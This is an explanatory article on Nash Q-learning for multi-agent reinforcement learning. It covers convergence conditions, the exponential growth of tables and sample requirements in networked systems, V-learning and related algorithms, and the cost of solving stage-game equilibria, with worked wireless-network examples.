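# Why Tabular Nash Q-Learning Does Not Scale, and What Neural Networks Change

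## What is Nash Q-learning, and what does it compute at each step?

Nash Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for several agents that share an environment but have separate, possibly conflicting, rewards. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) gives the standard account. Each agent learns by trial and error how much long-run reward to expect from each combination of the agents' actions in each situation. It assumes that from the next step onwards everyone will play a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. The original algorithm is tabular, meaning it stores one number for each combination of actions in each situation, and it solves a small game each time it updates one.

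Methods of this kind look attractive for computer networks, wireless links and power grids, where many devices with their own objectives affect one another. But in these systems the table becomes too large to store or fill, and the games become too large to solve. A neural network can replace the table, the step that solves the game, or both. How much this helps depends on whether the difficulty comes from the number of situations, the number of agents, or the inherent difficulty of finding an equilibrium. These are separate problems, so a neural network that eases one may not ease the others.

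### From one learner to several

The algorithm extends Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single agent. The agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and lands in a new state $s'$. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves one entry:

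$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the target, which combines one observed reward with the table's own estimate of what $s'$ is worth. Updating one estimate towards another in this way is called bootstrapping. The entries still settle on the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks slowly enough.

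*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a critical survey by Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), points out that single-agent Q-learning fails in two ways when a second learner shares the environment. First, an action's value now depends on what the other agents do at the same moment, so an entry for the agent's own action alone has no fixed correct value. Second, the maximum over the agent's own actions is a poor estimate of the next state's value, because the agent doesn't control the outcome by itself.

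The cure for the first problem is to index the table by everybody's actions. The underlying model is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and probabilities for moving between states. At every time step all agents choose at once. Their choices make up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and the joint action together with the current state determines every agent's reward and the odds of each next state. With one agent this is a Markov decision process, the usual setting for Q-learning. With one state it is an ordinary matrix game. (The general model is actually the older one: Shapley's convergence results came out four years before the first work on Markov decision processes, which Michael Littman, who brought stochastic games into machine learning,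 found out only after publishing on them, as Littman's *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* recounts.)

Nash Q-learning replaces the maximum with a value computed from a one-shot game. At a given state, each agent's Q-values for all the joint actions form a payoff matrix, and the agents' matrices together define a game called the stage game. Because the Q-values already include future rewards, each agent's payoff in a solution of the stage game is also an estimate of what the state is worth to that agent.

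Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted Q-learning to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. His algorithm, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the best expected payoff an agent can guarantee whatever its opponent does, which it computes with a linear program. The solution is often a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with set probabilities. Littman tested the algorithm in a small simulated soccer game. After a million steps of training, he froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The better minimax-Q policy won 37.5% of its games against its challenger, while the deterministic policies from ordinary Q-learning won none.

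### The update and the loop around it

Most networks are not zero-sum. Two neighbouring transmitters compete for a channel, but both lose if their packets collide. For such general-sum games Hu and Wellman put a Nash equilibrium of the stage game where Littman had the minimax value:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s'), \dots, Q_n(s')\big)\,\big]$$

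$Q_i(s')$ is agent $i$'s payoff matrix at the next state, and $r_i$ is the reward agent $i$ has just received. The Nash operator, $\mathrm{Nash}_i$, takes the whole stage game and returns agent $i$'s expected payoff at one of its equilibria. With a single agent, the operator reduces to a maximum and the formula becomes ordinary Q-learning.

One pass of the algorithm goes like this.

1. The agents are in state $s$ and each picks an action, sometimes at random so that they explore. Every agent then observes the full joint action, every agent's reward, and the next state $s'$.
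2. Each agent looks up the entries for $s'$ in all $n$ Q-tables. These form the stage game.
3. It solves the stage game for a Nash equilibrium and works out each agent's expected payoff there.
4. It updates the entry for $(s, \mathbf{a})$ in every agent's table. All other entries stay as they were.
5. The state $s'$ becomes the current state, and the loop starts again.

The third step is unusual because Nash Q-learning has to solve a game, whereas ordinary Q-learning only finds the largest value in a row of numbers. Nash Q-learning repeats this with every update, which takes a lot of computation long before the number of agents reaches that of a real network.

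### One update by hand

Take two neighbouring wireless transmitters, each choosing between low and high power. High power improves a transmitter's own signal and drowns out its neighbour's. Suppose that the agents have been learning for a while and that at the next state $s'$ their tables hold these values, agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2: low | Agent 2: high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1: low | 6, 5 | 1, 7 |
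| Agent 1: high | 8, 2 | 3, 4 |

Agent 1 does better with high power whatever agent 2 does (8 against 6, or 3 against 1), and so does agent 2 whatever agent 1 does (7 against 5, or 4 against 2). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to use high power, and the Nash operator returns 3 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. Both would do better if both used low power (6 and 5), but neither can reach that outcome by changing only its own action.

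Now suppose the agents reached $s'$ from a state $s$, where agent 1 chose low power and agent 2 chose high power. They received rewards of 1 and 2, and their old entries for that state and joint action were 2 and 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, agent 1's target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, and its entry moves from 2 to $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 3.7 = 2.85$. Agent 2's target is $2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 5.6$, and its entry moves from 5 to 5.3.

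If agent 1 had instead used the largest number in its own matrix, as a single-agent learner would, its target would have been $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. But agent 1 can get the 8 only if agent 2 chooses low power, which is against agent 2's interest. Nash Q-learning uses the equilibrium calculation to avoid this kind of overestimate.

### Why each agent also learns the others' values

To get the number 3, agent 1 needed agent 2's payoffs to work out that agent 2 would choose high power. This dependence is stronger when the equilibrium is mixed. For example, suppose a monitor (agent 1) wants to be on the same radio channel as an intruder (agent 2), while the intruder wants to be on a different one. The monitor's Q-values are 4 if both are on channel A, 2 if both are on channel B and 0 otherwise. The intruder's are 3 if the channels differ and 0 if they match.

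No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always gain by switching. In equilibrium, each side mixes its choices so that the other is indifferent between its options. The monitor picks each channel half the time, the only split that gives the intruder the same expected payoff, 1.5, from A and B. The intruder picks A a third of the time, because then the monitor's expected payoff from A, $4 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, equals its expected payoff from B, $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$. The monitor's strategy depends only on the intruder's payoffs, so a monitor that knew only its own payoff table could not compute it.

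An agent isn't given the other agents' Q-values, so it has to learn them as well as its own. In *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, an early outline of the method for two players, Hu (1998) has each agent keep two tables for every state, one for its own values and one for the other agent's, and update both after seeing both rewards. With $n$ agents, each agent keeps $n$ such tables. Different agents' copies of the same table agree as long as the agents see the same rewards and run the same procedure. Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020) state this assumption explicitly for a later variant of the algorithm in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*.

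These are strong requirements. Tesauro, who proposed an alternative called Hyper-Q in 2003, objected that multi-agent versions of Q-learning needed knowledge of other agents' payoffs and Q-functions, and assumed that everyone always plays game-theoretically. Hyper-Q instead estimates the other agents' strategies from their actions. The objection has little force in a simulator, where one program can see every reward, but more in a live network with several owners, where a device may be able to see its neighbour's traffic but has no obvious way to see what the neighbour gains from it.

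### When the values converge

Nash Q-learning tries to learn the Nash Q-values, which are each agent's expected discounted return if the group takes a given joint action now and then follows a particular equilibrium of the whole stochastic game. Every finite stochastic game with discounted rewards has at least one equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state. Once the tables hold the Nash Q-values for such an equilibrium, solving the stage game at each state recovers that equilibrium, and further updates leave the tables unchanged on average. It is harder to prove that learning converges to these values.

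Hu and Wellman proved that Nash Q-learning converges under certain conditions. As in single-agent Q-learning, the agents must visit every state and joint action infinitely often, and the learning rate must shrink in the right way. Nash Q-learning also requires a condition on the stage games. Let $\pi Q_i$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff when the agents play the joint strategy $\pi$. One of the following must hold:

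- Every stage game that comes up during learning has a global optimum, a joint strategy $\pi^*$ at which every agent gets its highest possible payoff: $\pi^* Q_i \ge \pi Q_i$ for every $\pi$ and every $i$.
- Every stage game that comes up during learning has a saddle point. This is a Nash equilibrium with an added property: if the other agents deviate from it, the agent that stays put does at least as well as before. In symbols, $\pi_i \pi^*_{-i} Q_i \le \pi^*_i \pi^*_{-i} Q_i \le \pi^*_i \pi_{-i} Q_i$, where $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$.

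The agents must also use the payoffs at that global optimum, or at that saddle point, in their updates.

A game in which all agents share one payoff always has a global optimum, and a two-player zero-sum game always has a saddle point. The power game above is not zero-sum, but it also has a saddle point, because if one transmitter drops to low power, the other gains. The game between the monitor and the intruder has neither. The monitor's expected payoff is 4/3 in equilibrium, but its half-and-half strategy would earn only 1 if the intruder always chose channel B.

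The conditions do their work by making the Nash operator stable. Suppose two versions of the tables, $Q$ and $\hat{Q}$, differ by at most $d$ in any entry, and let $\sigma$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ be global optima of their stage games at some state. Since $\hat{\sigma}$ is best for agent $i$ under $\hat{Q}$, it pays at least as much there as $\sigma$ does, and so

$$\sigma Q_i - \hat{\sigma}\hat{Q}_i \;\le\; \sigma Q_i - \sigma \hat{Q}_i \;\le\; d.$$

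The last step holds because averages of numbers that differ by at most $d$ also differ by at most $d$. The same argument works with the two versions swapped, so the state's value changes by at most $d$, and discounting reduces that to $\gamma d$. Each round of updates therefore brings any two sets of tables closer together, so there can be only one fixed point, and the shrinking learning rate averages out the noise. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the full argument and notes that it also works for saddle points, because all saddle points of a stage game have equal value. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) cites the corresponding fact for global optima.

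Shoham and colleagues thought real problems almost never meet the condition. It must hold for every intermediate stage game built from partly learned values, and nobody can check that before training starts. They also found it hard to think of natural cases outside shared-payoff and zero-sum games. The power game is arguably one, but there is no guarantee that its tables would meet the condition throughout learning. The first version of the theorem, from 1998, led to a dispute over how it should be stated, which ended only with papers by Michael Bowling and by Littman and with Hu and Wellman's own journal version.

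*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) recasts Nash Q-learning as two simpler rules. An agent can take the maximum of its own Q-values over all joint actions where there is a global optimum, and the minimax value where there is a saddle point. Neither rule requires a general equilibrium solver or the other agents' Q-tables, but the agent must know in advance which kind of game it is in. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* similarly concludes that the equilibrium calculation is unnecessary for convergence under assumptions of this type. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only in games where Nash Q-learning does not need this calculation, which is its most distinctive and most computationally demanding step.

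Later authors have mostly kept the condition anyway. Zehfroosh and Tanner assume it for their variant, and *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) calls it classical and omits its own convergence proof because it is essentially the same as the original. The two definitions also reappear in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023), which replaces the tables with linear function approximation.

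### The two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested Nash Q-learning on two games in which two players move across a grid. Both games had stage games that violated the convergence condition. Learning still converged every time in the first game, which has one equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. Rawat gives Nash Q-learning's success rate as 100% in the first game and between 68% and 90% in the second, and that of independent single-agent learners as 20% in the first. Hu and Wellman compared Nash Q-learning with single-agent learning by how often the two players ended up on a jointly optimal path, and Nash Q-learning did better in both games. Both players also did better when only one of them used Nash Q-learning than when neither did.

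The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and the difference between the two games was the number of equilibria. Two small two-player games are weak evidence for a general rule, but a simple example shows how multiple equilibria can cause problems. Suppose two nodes share a channel and have to take turns. If node 1 goes first, the values are 5 for node 1 and 3 for node 2. If node 2 goes first, they are 3 and 5. If both go or both hold back, they get nothing. Either order is an equilibrium. (There is also a mixed one, worth 1.875 to each.) Now suppose node 1's solver returns the equilibrium in which node 1 goes first, and node 2's solver returns the one in which node 2 does. Each node then updates its own value towards 5, for a total of 10, even though no joint action is worth more than 8. Each node's copy of the other's table stops matching the original. If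 the nodes act on the equilibria they computed, both go at once and get nothing.

A shared rule for choosing among equilibria makes the nodes agree, but small changes in the entries can still cause large changes in their values. For example, both nodes could always pick the equilibrium with the larger total. Here the totals tie at 8, so changing one entry by 0.01 can switch the choice and move node 1's value from 5 to 3. The convergence proof has to exclude such jumps, and they become a bigger concern once the values are only approximate.

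Something similar may have happened in a small simulation by Rawat, in which two firms repeatedly chose how much to produce. The game had one state and three pure equilibria, and Nash Q-learning chose among them with the largest-total rule. Over 20 runs it averaged a quantity of 2.89 with a standard error of 0.33, where the symmetric equilibrium is 3. Independent Q-learners, which use no game theory, averaged 2.95 with a standard error of 0.05. All three equilibria give the firms a combined profit of 18, so estimation error could easily have changed which one the rule selected from run to run. In a companion pricing game with only one pure equilibrium, both methods found it exactly. Neither game needs randomised play, so both are easy for independent learners, but they show that the equilibrium step isn't always worth the extra computation.

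Shoham and colleagues objected in principle that if agents need an outside device to select an equilibrium for them, the device is doing the coordinating, and the purpose of the learning is unclear. Looking back years later, Littman was not sure that the general-sum case "can be meaningfully solved".

### What changes in a networked system

A networked system here is one whose agents sit at the nodes of a graph, where what happens at a node depends mainly on that node and its neighbours. Examples include routers that pass packets along links, transmitters within interference range of one another, and generators on a power grid. Each node has a local state, such as the length of its queue, and the state of the whole system is the list of all local states.

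Nash Q-learning needs the state of every agent. Suppose three transmitters sit in a row, each with a queue that is either empty or backed up. Node 3 never interferes with node 1 directly, but it can block node 2, which then builds up a queue and becomes more likely to interfere with node 1 later. If node 1 indexed its table by its own queue alone, a single entry would combine situations with quite different futures, and the stage game built from such entries would not describe any actual state. So the table covers all eight combinations of queues. If each node can either send or wait, there are also eight joint actions, which makes 64 entries per agent. A fourth node would bring that to 256.

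Any computer can handle three nodes, but the multiplication was a concern from the beginning. Hu's 1998 outline lists function approximation, which replaces the table with a parametrised formula, as future work for reducing the large action space.

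## How fast do the tables, and the experience needed to fill them, grow?

The three transmitters needed 64 entries per agent because a Q-table has one entry for every pair of state and joint action. With $|S|$ states and $|A_i|$ actions for agent $i$, one table has $|S| \times |A_1| \times \cdots \times |A_n|$ entries. Nash Q-learning uses one table per agent, so if every agent has the same number of actions, $|A|$, the total is

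$$n\,|S|\,|A|^n.$$

This count covers one set of tables, which is enough in a simulator where one program does all the learning. In Hu and Wellman's original setting, every agent keeps its own copy of all $n$ tables, so the system stores $n$ times as much.

In a network, the number of states $|S|$ grows exponentially with the number of nodes $n$, as the number of joint actions does. If each node has $k$ possible local statuses, the system has $k^n$ states, and the tables have $n\,(k|A|)^n$ entries in total. Suppose each node has a queue that is empty, half full or full, and a choice of four power levels. Then there are $3^n$ states and $4^n$ joint actions, so the tables have $n \cdot 12^n$ entries.

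| Nodes | States, $3^n$ | Joint actions, $4^n$ | Entries, $n \cdot 12^n$ | Memory at 8 bytes an entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 288 | 2.3 kilobytes |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 1.24 million | 10 megabytes |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.05 million | $6.2 \times 10^{11}$ | 5 terabytes |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.1 trillion | $7.7 \times 10^{22}$ | $6 \times 10^{11}$ terabytes |

The tables for five nodes fit on a phone and those for ten fit on a single large hard disk, but those for twenty are far too large for any computer. Better hardware helps little, because each extra node makes every table 12 times longer. A machine with a thousand times the memory needed for ten nodes could handle only twelve.

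### Many states and many joint actions

The 12 in this example is the number of situations the network can be in, 3, times the number of joint actions the agents can take, 4. Either number can be large while the other is small. Two robots in a big warehouse have many states but few joint actions. Ten firms that set prices in an unchanging market have one state, but if each can choose among four prices, they have about a million joint actions.

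Having many rows and having long rows also call for different remedies. A function that generalises across similar states can replace billions of rows of the table. But if it has one output per joint action, as an ordinary Q-network has one output per action, ten nodes still require about a million outputs for each agent. Dropping the joint-action index, or using structure in how the agents affect one another, shortens each row but leaves the number of rows unchanged. With a single value per state and agent, the ten-node network needs only 590,490 numbers, but the twenty-node network still needs 70 billion.

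*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014) proposed ON-SGSP, an early attempt to scale to more states. In this actor-critic method, the critic estimates how good the current strategies are and the actor gradually improves them. Each agent stores values for states and probabilities for its own actions, so it has no table over joint actions and no stage game to solve. It does have to observe the other agents' rewards, because its policy update uses every agent's prediction errors.

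The test was a game in which two agents on a 30-by-30 grid try to come together and stay together. Each agent can be in any of 900 cells, which gives 810,000 states. Each has up to five moves, so there are at most 25 joint actions, and Nash Q-learning's two tables need about 40 million entries, or roughly 320 megabytes. The tables were small enough to store, but Nash Q-learning took nearly 50 hours to run 50 million steps because it solved a two-player game at every step. ON-SGSP ran the same number of steps in about 42 minutes. It brought the agents to within a 4-by-4 block of cells after about 20 million steps. Nash Q-learning got them to within an 8-by-8 block, and its strategy was still changing at the end of the run.

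One reason may be that 50 million steps spread over 20 million pairs of state and joint action give only about two and a half visits per pair, too few to average out any randomness. The same number of steps gives ON-SGSP about 60 visits per state.

This is a narrower test of scale than the number of states suggests. There were only two agents, and by the reward formula both always receive the same reward, so the game belongs to the shared-payoff class in which Nash Q-learning doesn't need its equilibrium step. When Prasad and colleagues let the values and strategies depend only on the distance between the agents along each axis, the number of states fell from 810,000 to 900, and ON-SGSP converged in about five seconds. They knew in advance that only the distance mattered, whereas a neural network would have to learn something like this from data.

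### The experience needed with two players

Even with unlimited memory, the agents would still have to fill the tables. One step of play updates the same entry in every agent's table, so the ten-node network has $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion, pairs of state and joint action to visit. At a thousand steps a second, visiting each pair exactly once would take about two years for ten nodes and about 120 billion years for twenty. When the next state is random, one visit isn't enough, and the agents have to average over many. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. This is why a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, appears in nearly all the results below.

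Hu and Wellman's convergence theorem has no such number in it, since it only describes what happens after infinitely many visits. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, worked out finite counts for two-player zero-sum games. In their setting play comes in episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. There are $S$ states, and the players have $A$ and $B$ actions. The aim is a pair of policies for which the two players' possible gains from switching to a best response add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, as all the bounds here do, they showed:

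- An optimistic version of Nash Q-learning needs about $H^5 SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.
- A new algorithm, Nash V-learning, needs about $H^6 S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$.
- No algorithm can do better than about $H^3 S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.

The optimistic version explores differently from the original. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every Q-value, and the gap between them narrows as visits to that entry accumulate. The players act on these estimates, so rarely tried joint actions look attractive until the players have tried them more often. The best earlier bound grew with $S^2$, so reducing this to $S$ was already a large improvement.

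The difference between $AB$ and $A+B$ matters only when the players have many actions. With 100 actions each and ten steps per episode, Nash V-learning's bound is a fifth of Nash Q-learning's. With four actions each, it is five times larger because it has an extra factor of $H$. By these bounds, the joint table is the better choice for the two-node network. V-learning is interesting because a sum grows much more slowly than a product as players join.

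### How V-learning avoids the joint actions

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, turned the idea into a general method for any number of players and cut the cost by a factor of $H$. For each state $s$ and step $h$, an agent stores one number, $V_h(s)$, which estimates its total reward from there on. It also stores a policy over its own actions, and a count $t$ of its visits. After acting, it observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and it updates

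$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\,\big],$$

where $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$ is the learning rate and $\beta_t$ is a bonus for exploration that shrinks with $t$. It caps the result at the largest reward still possible.

This looks like Q-learning with the action removed. The agent can't choose an action from $V_h(s)$ alone, so V-learning uses a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options when you see only the payoff of the option you chose. Each state and step has its own bandit, which receives the loss $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ for the action just taken and moves probability towards actions whose losses have been low.

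V-learning needs adversarial bandits, whose guarantees hold even if an opponent sets the losses. Each agent can treat the others as part of what makes its losses change. A transmitter that keeps losing packets at high power will use high power less often, without needing to record which neighbour caused the loss. Over $t$ visits to a state, the bandit's average shortfall against the best fixed action is about $\sqrt{A/t}$, however many joint actions the others can choose from. Reducing this shortfall to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $A/\varepsilon^2$ visits per state, which explains the dependence on $A$ alone.

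V-learning also removes much of the information problem that Tesauro raised, since an agent doesn't need the other agents' rewards or even their actions. In a network, though, each agent still needs the state of every node.

V-learning's guarantee applies to a mixture of the policies from the whole of training, and the last policy on its own may be poor. To play the mixture, an agent first draws a random past episode. At each step it then looks up an earlier visit to the current state and uses the policy it had at that time, so it must store its past policies. Jin and colleagues put the memory for $K$ episodes at about $HSK$ times the sum of the agents' action counts, against $HS$ times the product of those counts for an explicit joint policy. They point out that the memory for the stored policies grows only linearly with the number of agents, but it also grows with $K$, which is large. With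 ten nodes and four actions each, the sum is 40 and the product is about a million, so by these formulas the stored policies take more memory than the joint policy after about 26,000 episodes. The guarantee needs at least several hundred thousand episodes in this example, even with very short episodes and a loose error tolerance.

### Nash Q-learning with less memory

The optimistic version of Nash Q-learning has the same problem, since its final policy also mixes policies from throughout training. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) removes this problem for two-player zero-sum games with a variant called ME-Nash-QL. ME-Nash-QL makes updates less noisy by splitting each estimate of the next state's value into a reference that settles early and a small correction. It produces one policy per player that depends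 only on the current state and step, so no training history needs to be stored.

The table compares the methods, with experience measured in samples. A sample is a single step of play, so an episode counts as $H$ samples. $T$ is the total number of samples.

| Method, two-player zero-sum | Samples needed | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | $H^6 SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $SABT$ |
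| V-learning (2021 version) | $H^6 S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $S(A+B)T$ |
| ME-Nash-QL | $H^4 SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $SABH$ |
| Lower bound | $H^4 S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | |

ME-Nash-QL needs only enough memory to store one Q-table for each step of the episode. It also needs fewer samples than V-learning when episodes are long, roughly when the smaller of $A$ and $B$ is well below $H^2$. However, its sample bound holds only once the number of samples $T$ exceeds about $SABH^{10}$. In the two-node network $SAB$ is 144, so with ten steps per episode this threshold is about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ samples. This is more than the number of samples given by the bound unless the target error is below about 0.001, on a scale where the total reward can reach 10. The best earlier method with the same bound has a threshold of about $S^3ABH^4$, which is lower for small games like this one and higher once $S$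 exceeds $H^3$.

ME-Nash-QL is memory-efficient only in that it stores little beyond the table. Li and colleagues also extend it to general-sum games with many players, where the number of samples it needs again grows with the product of all the players' action counts.

These results all concern tables. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyze the error from replacing the table with an approximation, again for two-player zero-sum games, in *Finite-Sample Regret Analysis of Nash Q-Learning with Random-Feature Approximation*.

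### With many players, the target matters

With more than two players and general-sum rewards, the number of samples needed depends on which kind of equilibrium the agents are trying to learn. Song, Mei and Bai (2021) explain in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* that, for an approximate Nash equilibrium, this number must grow exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. This follows from earlier lower bounds for single-step games, and it holds even if each player has just two actions and every observed payoff is exact.

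This limit comes from missing information, so it would remain even with unlimited computing power. It is separate from the difficulty of finding an equilibrium once all the payoffs are known. A neural network can help only where the payoffs are regular enough for it to predict the payoffs of joint actions nobody has tried.

The exponential growth disappears for a looser target, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal determines a suggested joint action, and no agent can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal and do something else. In the earlier game, two nodes share a channel. The one that goes first gets 5 and the other gets 3, but both get nothing if they don't take turns. Suppose a base station tosses a fair coin to decide who goes first. Each node then averages 4. A node that ignored the coin and always tried to go first would collide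 half the time and average 2.5, and one that always held back would average 1.5. So the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it is fairer than either fixed order.

Such equilibria are easier to learn because they emerge from agents learning separately. Suppose the agents play a one-step game many times, and no agent could have earned more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round by always playing a single action. If the shared signal picks one of those past rounds at random and proposes its joint action, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by ignoring the signal, so the record of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Each agent can keep this possible gain small with a bandit algorithm, and the number of rounds this takes depends on the size of its own action set.

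In a two-player zero-sum game, the same record also gives a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 averages $v$. Player 1 can't get more than $v$ by ignoring the signal, so player 2's half of the record, played alone, limits player 1 to an average of $v$. Likewise, player 1's half guarantees player 1 at least $v$ on average, so the players can drop the signal and each play their own half. Dropping the signal fails in the channel game. If each node went half the time without a shared coin, each would average only 2, and either could raise its own average to 2.5 by always going.

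V-learning extends the argument to games with many states by running a bandit algorithm at each state. Song et al. and Jin et al. both show that about $H^5 S \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to learn an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, where $\max_i A_i$ is the number of actions available to the agent with the most. The agents can train without communicating, but to play the resulting policy they need a shared random seed, broadcast once at the start.

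How much is lost by accepting the looser target depends on the application. In a wireless network, a base station can easily broadcast a signal, but rival firms on a power grid may not want one. The guarantee is also for policies that depend on earlier events in the episode, whereas Nash Q-learning looks for policies that depend only on the current state. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) notes that even coarse correlated equilibria are computationally intractable in general for these simpler policies.

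In some games, agents can learn a Nash equilibrium in a moderate number of episodes. In a Markov potential game, a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy, so all the agents are in effect maximizing the same function. Song and colleagues reduce learning in these games to single-agent learning, and the number of episodes grows with the sum of the action counts. However, their bound has a factor of $1/\varepsilon^3$, where the other bounds have $1/\varepsilon^2$.

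### The bounds in 2026

The most recent overview, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), covers Markov games only when the learner has a simulator that can start from any state and try any joint action. The direct approach is to try every combination of state and joint action equally often, estimate the game, and solve the estimate. This takes about $H^4 S \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Q-FTRL, an algorithm from 2022, chooses adaptively which combinations to try and needs about $H^4 S \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. It finds Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and coarse correlated equilibria in other games. The lower bound has $\max_i A_i$ in place of the sum. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this many samples are enough, but nobody has found an algorithm that achieves it.

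For ten nodes with four actions each, the product is about a million, the sum is 40 and the maximum is 4. The open question therefore concerns a factor of ten at most, between the sum and the maximum. The much larger saving, from the product to the sum, has already been made. But $S$ appears in all three formulas, and researchers who say they have broken the "curse of multi-agency" hold it fixed as agents join, whereas in a network it grows with the number of nodes. With ten steps per episode and an error of 1, the direct approach needs about $6 \times 10^{14}$ samples for ten nodes, and Q-FTRL needs about $2 \times 10^{10}$. For twenty nodes, Q-FTRL needs about $3 \times 10^{15}$, which is more than the direct approach needs for ten.

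## Why is it expensive to solve for an equilibrium at every update?

Nash Q-learning has to solve a stage game at every update, even when the tables fit in memory and the agents have enough experience to fill them. In the grid test by Prasad and colleagues, Nash Q-learning took about 3.6 milliseconds a step, while their method, which solves no games, took about 0.05. The stage games in that test had at most 25 joint actions, far fewer than the stage games of a real network have.

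### Two players with opposed interests

The easiest case is a two-player zero-sum stage game. A single matrix $Q(s)$ describes it, since agent 1 wants the entries to be large and agent 2 wants them to be small. Agent 1 needs the probabilities $x_a$ that guarantee it the highest average payoff $v$, and it finds them with a linear program:

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_a\,Q(s,a,b) \ge v \ \text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_a x_a = 1, \qquad x_a \ge 0.$$

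Each action $b$ of the opponent gives one constraint. Together, these constraints ensure that agent 1 averages at least $v$ whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the intruder lost whatever the monitor gained, which was 4 for a match on channel A and 2 for a match on channel B. If the monitor picks A with probability $x$, the constraints are $4x \ge v$ and $2(1-x) \ge v$. The largest $v$ that satisfies both is 4/3, at $x = 1/3$.

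The program has one unknown for each action, plus $v$. Standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the matrix. A second program of the same kind gives the opponent's strategy. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, so the Nash operator has only one possible value.

### A cheaper step for zero-sum games

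Polynomial time can still be slow when the program runs millions of times. Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, replaced most of the linear programs with a formula. They give each player a reference strategy, called a prior and written $\rho_1$ or $\rho_2$, and penalize it for straying from that prior. With the penalty, the solution has a closed form. If both players have the same penalty setting $\beta$, agent 1's strategy is

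$$\pi_1(a) \propto \rho_1(a)\,e^{\beta \tilde{Q}(a)}, \qquad \tilde{Q}(a) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_b \rho_2(b)\,e^{-\beta Q(a,b)}.$$

Here $\tilde{Q}(a)$ is a softened version of the worst payoff the opponent can inflict on action $a$. The first formula shifts probability from the prior towards actions with high $\tilde{Q}(a)$. Computing both takes one pass over the matrix. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty weak, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the players stick to their priors.

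On its own, the formula can give strategies far from the equilibrium. In the zero-sum monitor game, with $\beta = 1$ and priors that pick each channel half the time, it gives a 53% probability that the monitor chooses A, compared with 33% at equilibrium. An earlier algorithm that kept $\beta$ fixed does not reach an equilibrium in general. Guan and colleagues therefore solve the linear programs occasionally, use the resulting equilibrium strategies as the new priors, and lower $\beta$ during learning. With the equilibrium as the prior and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives 33.1%.

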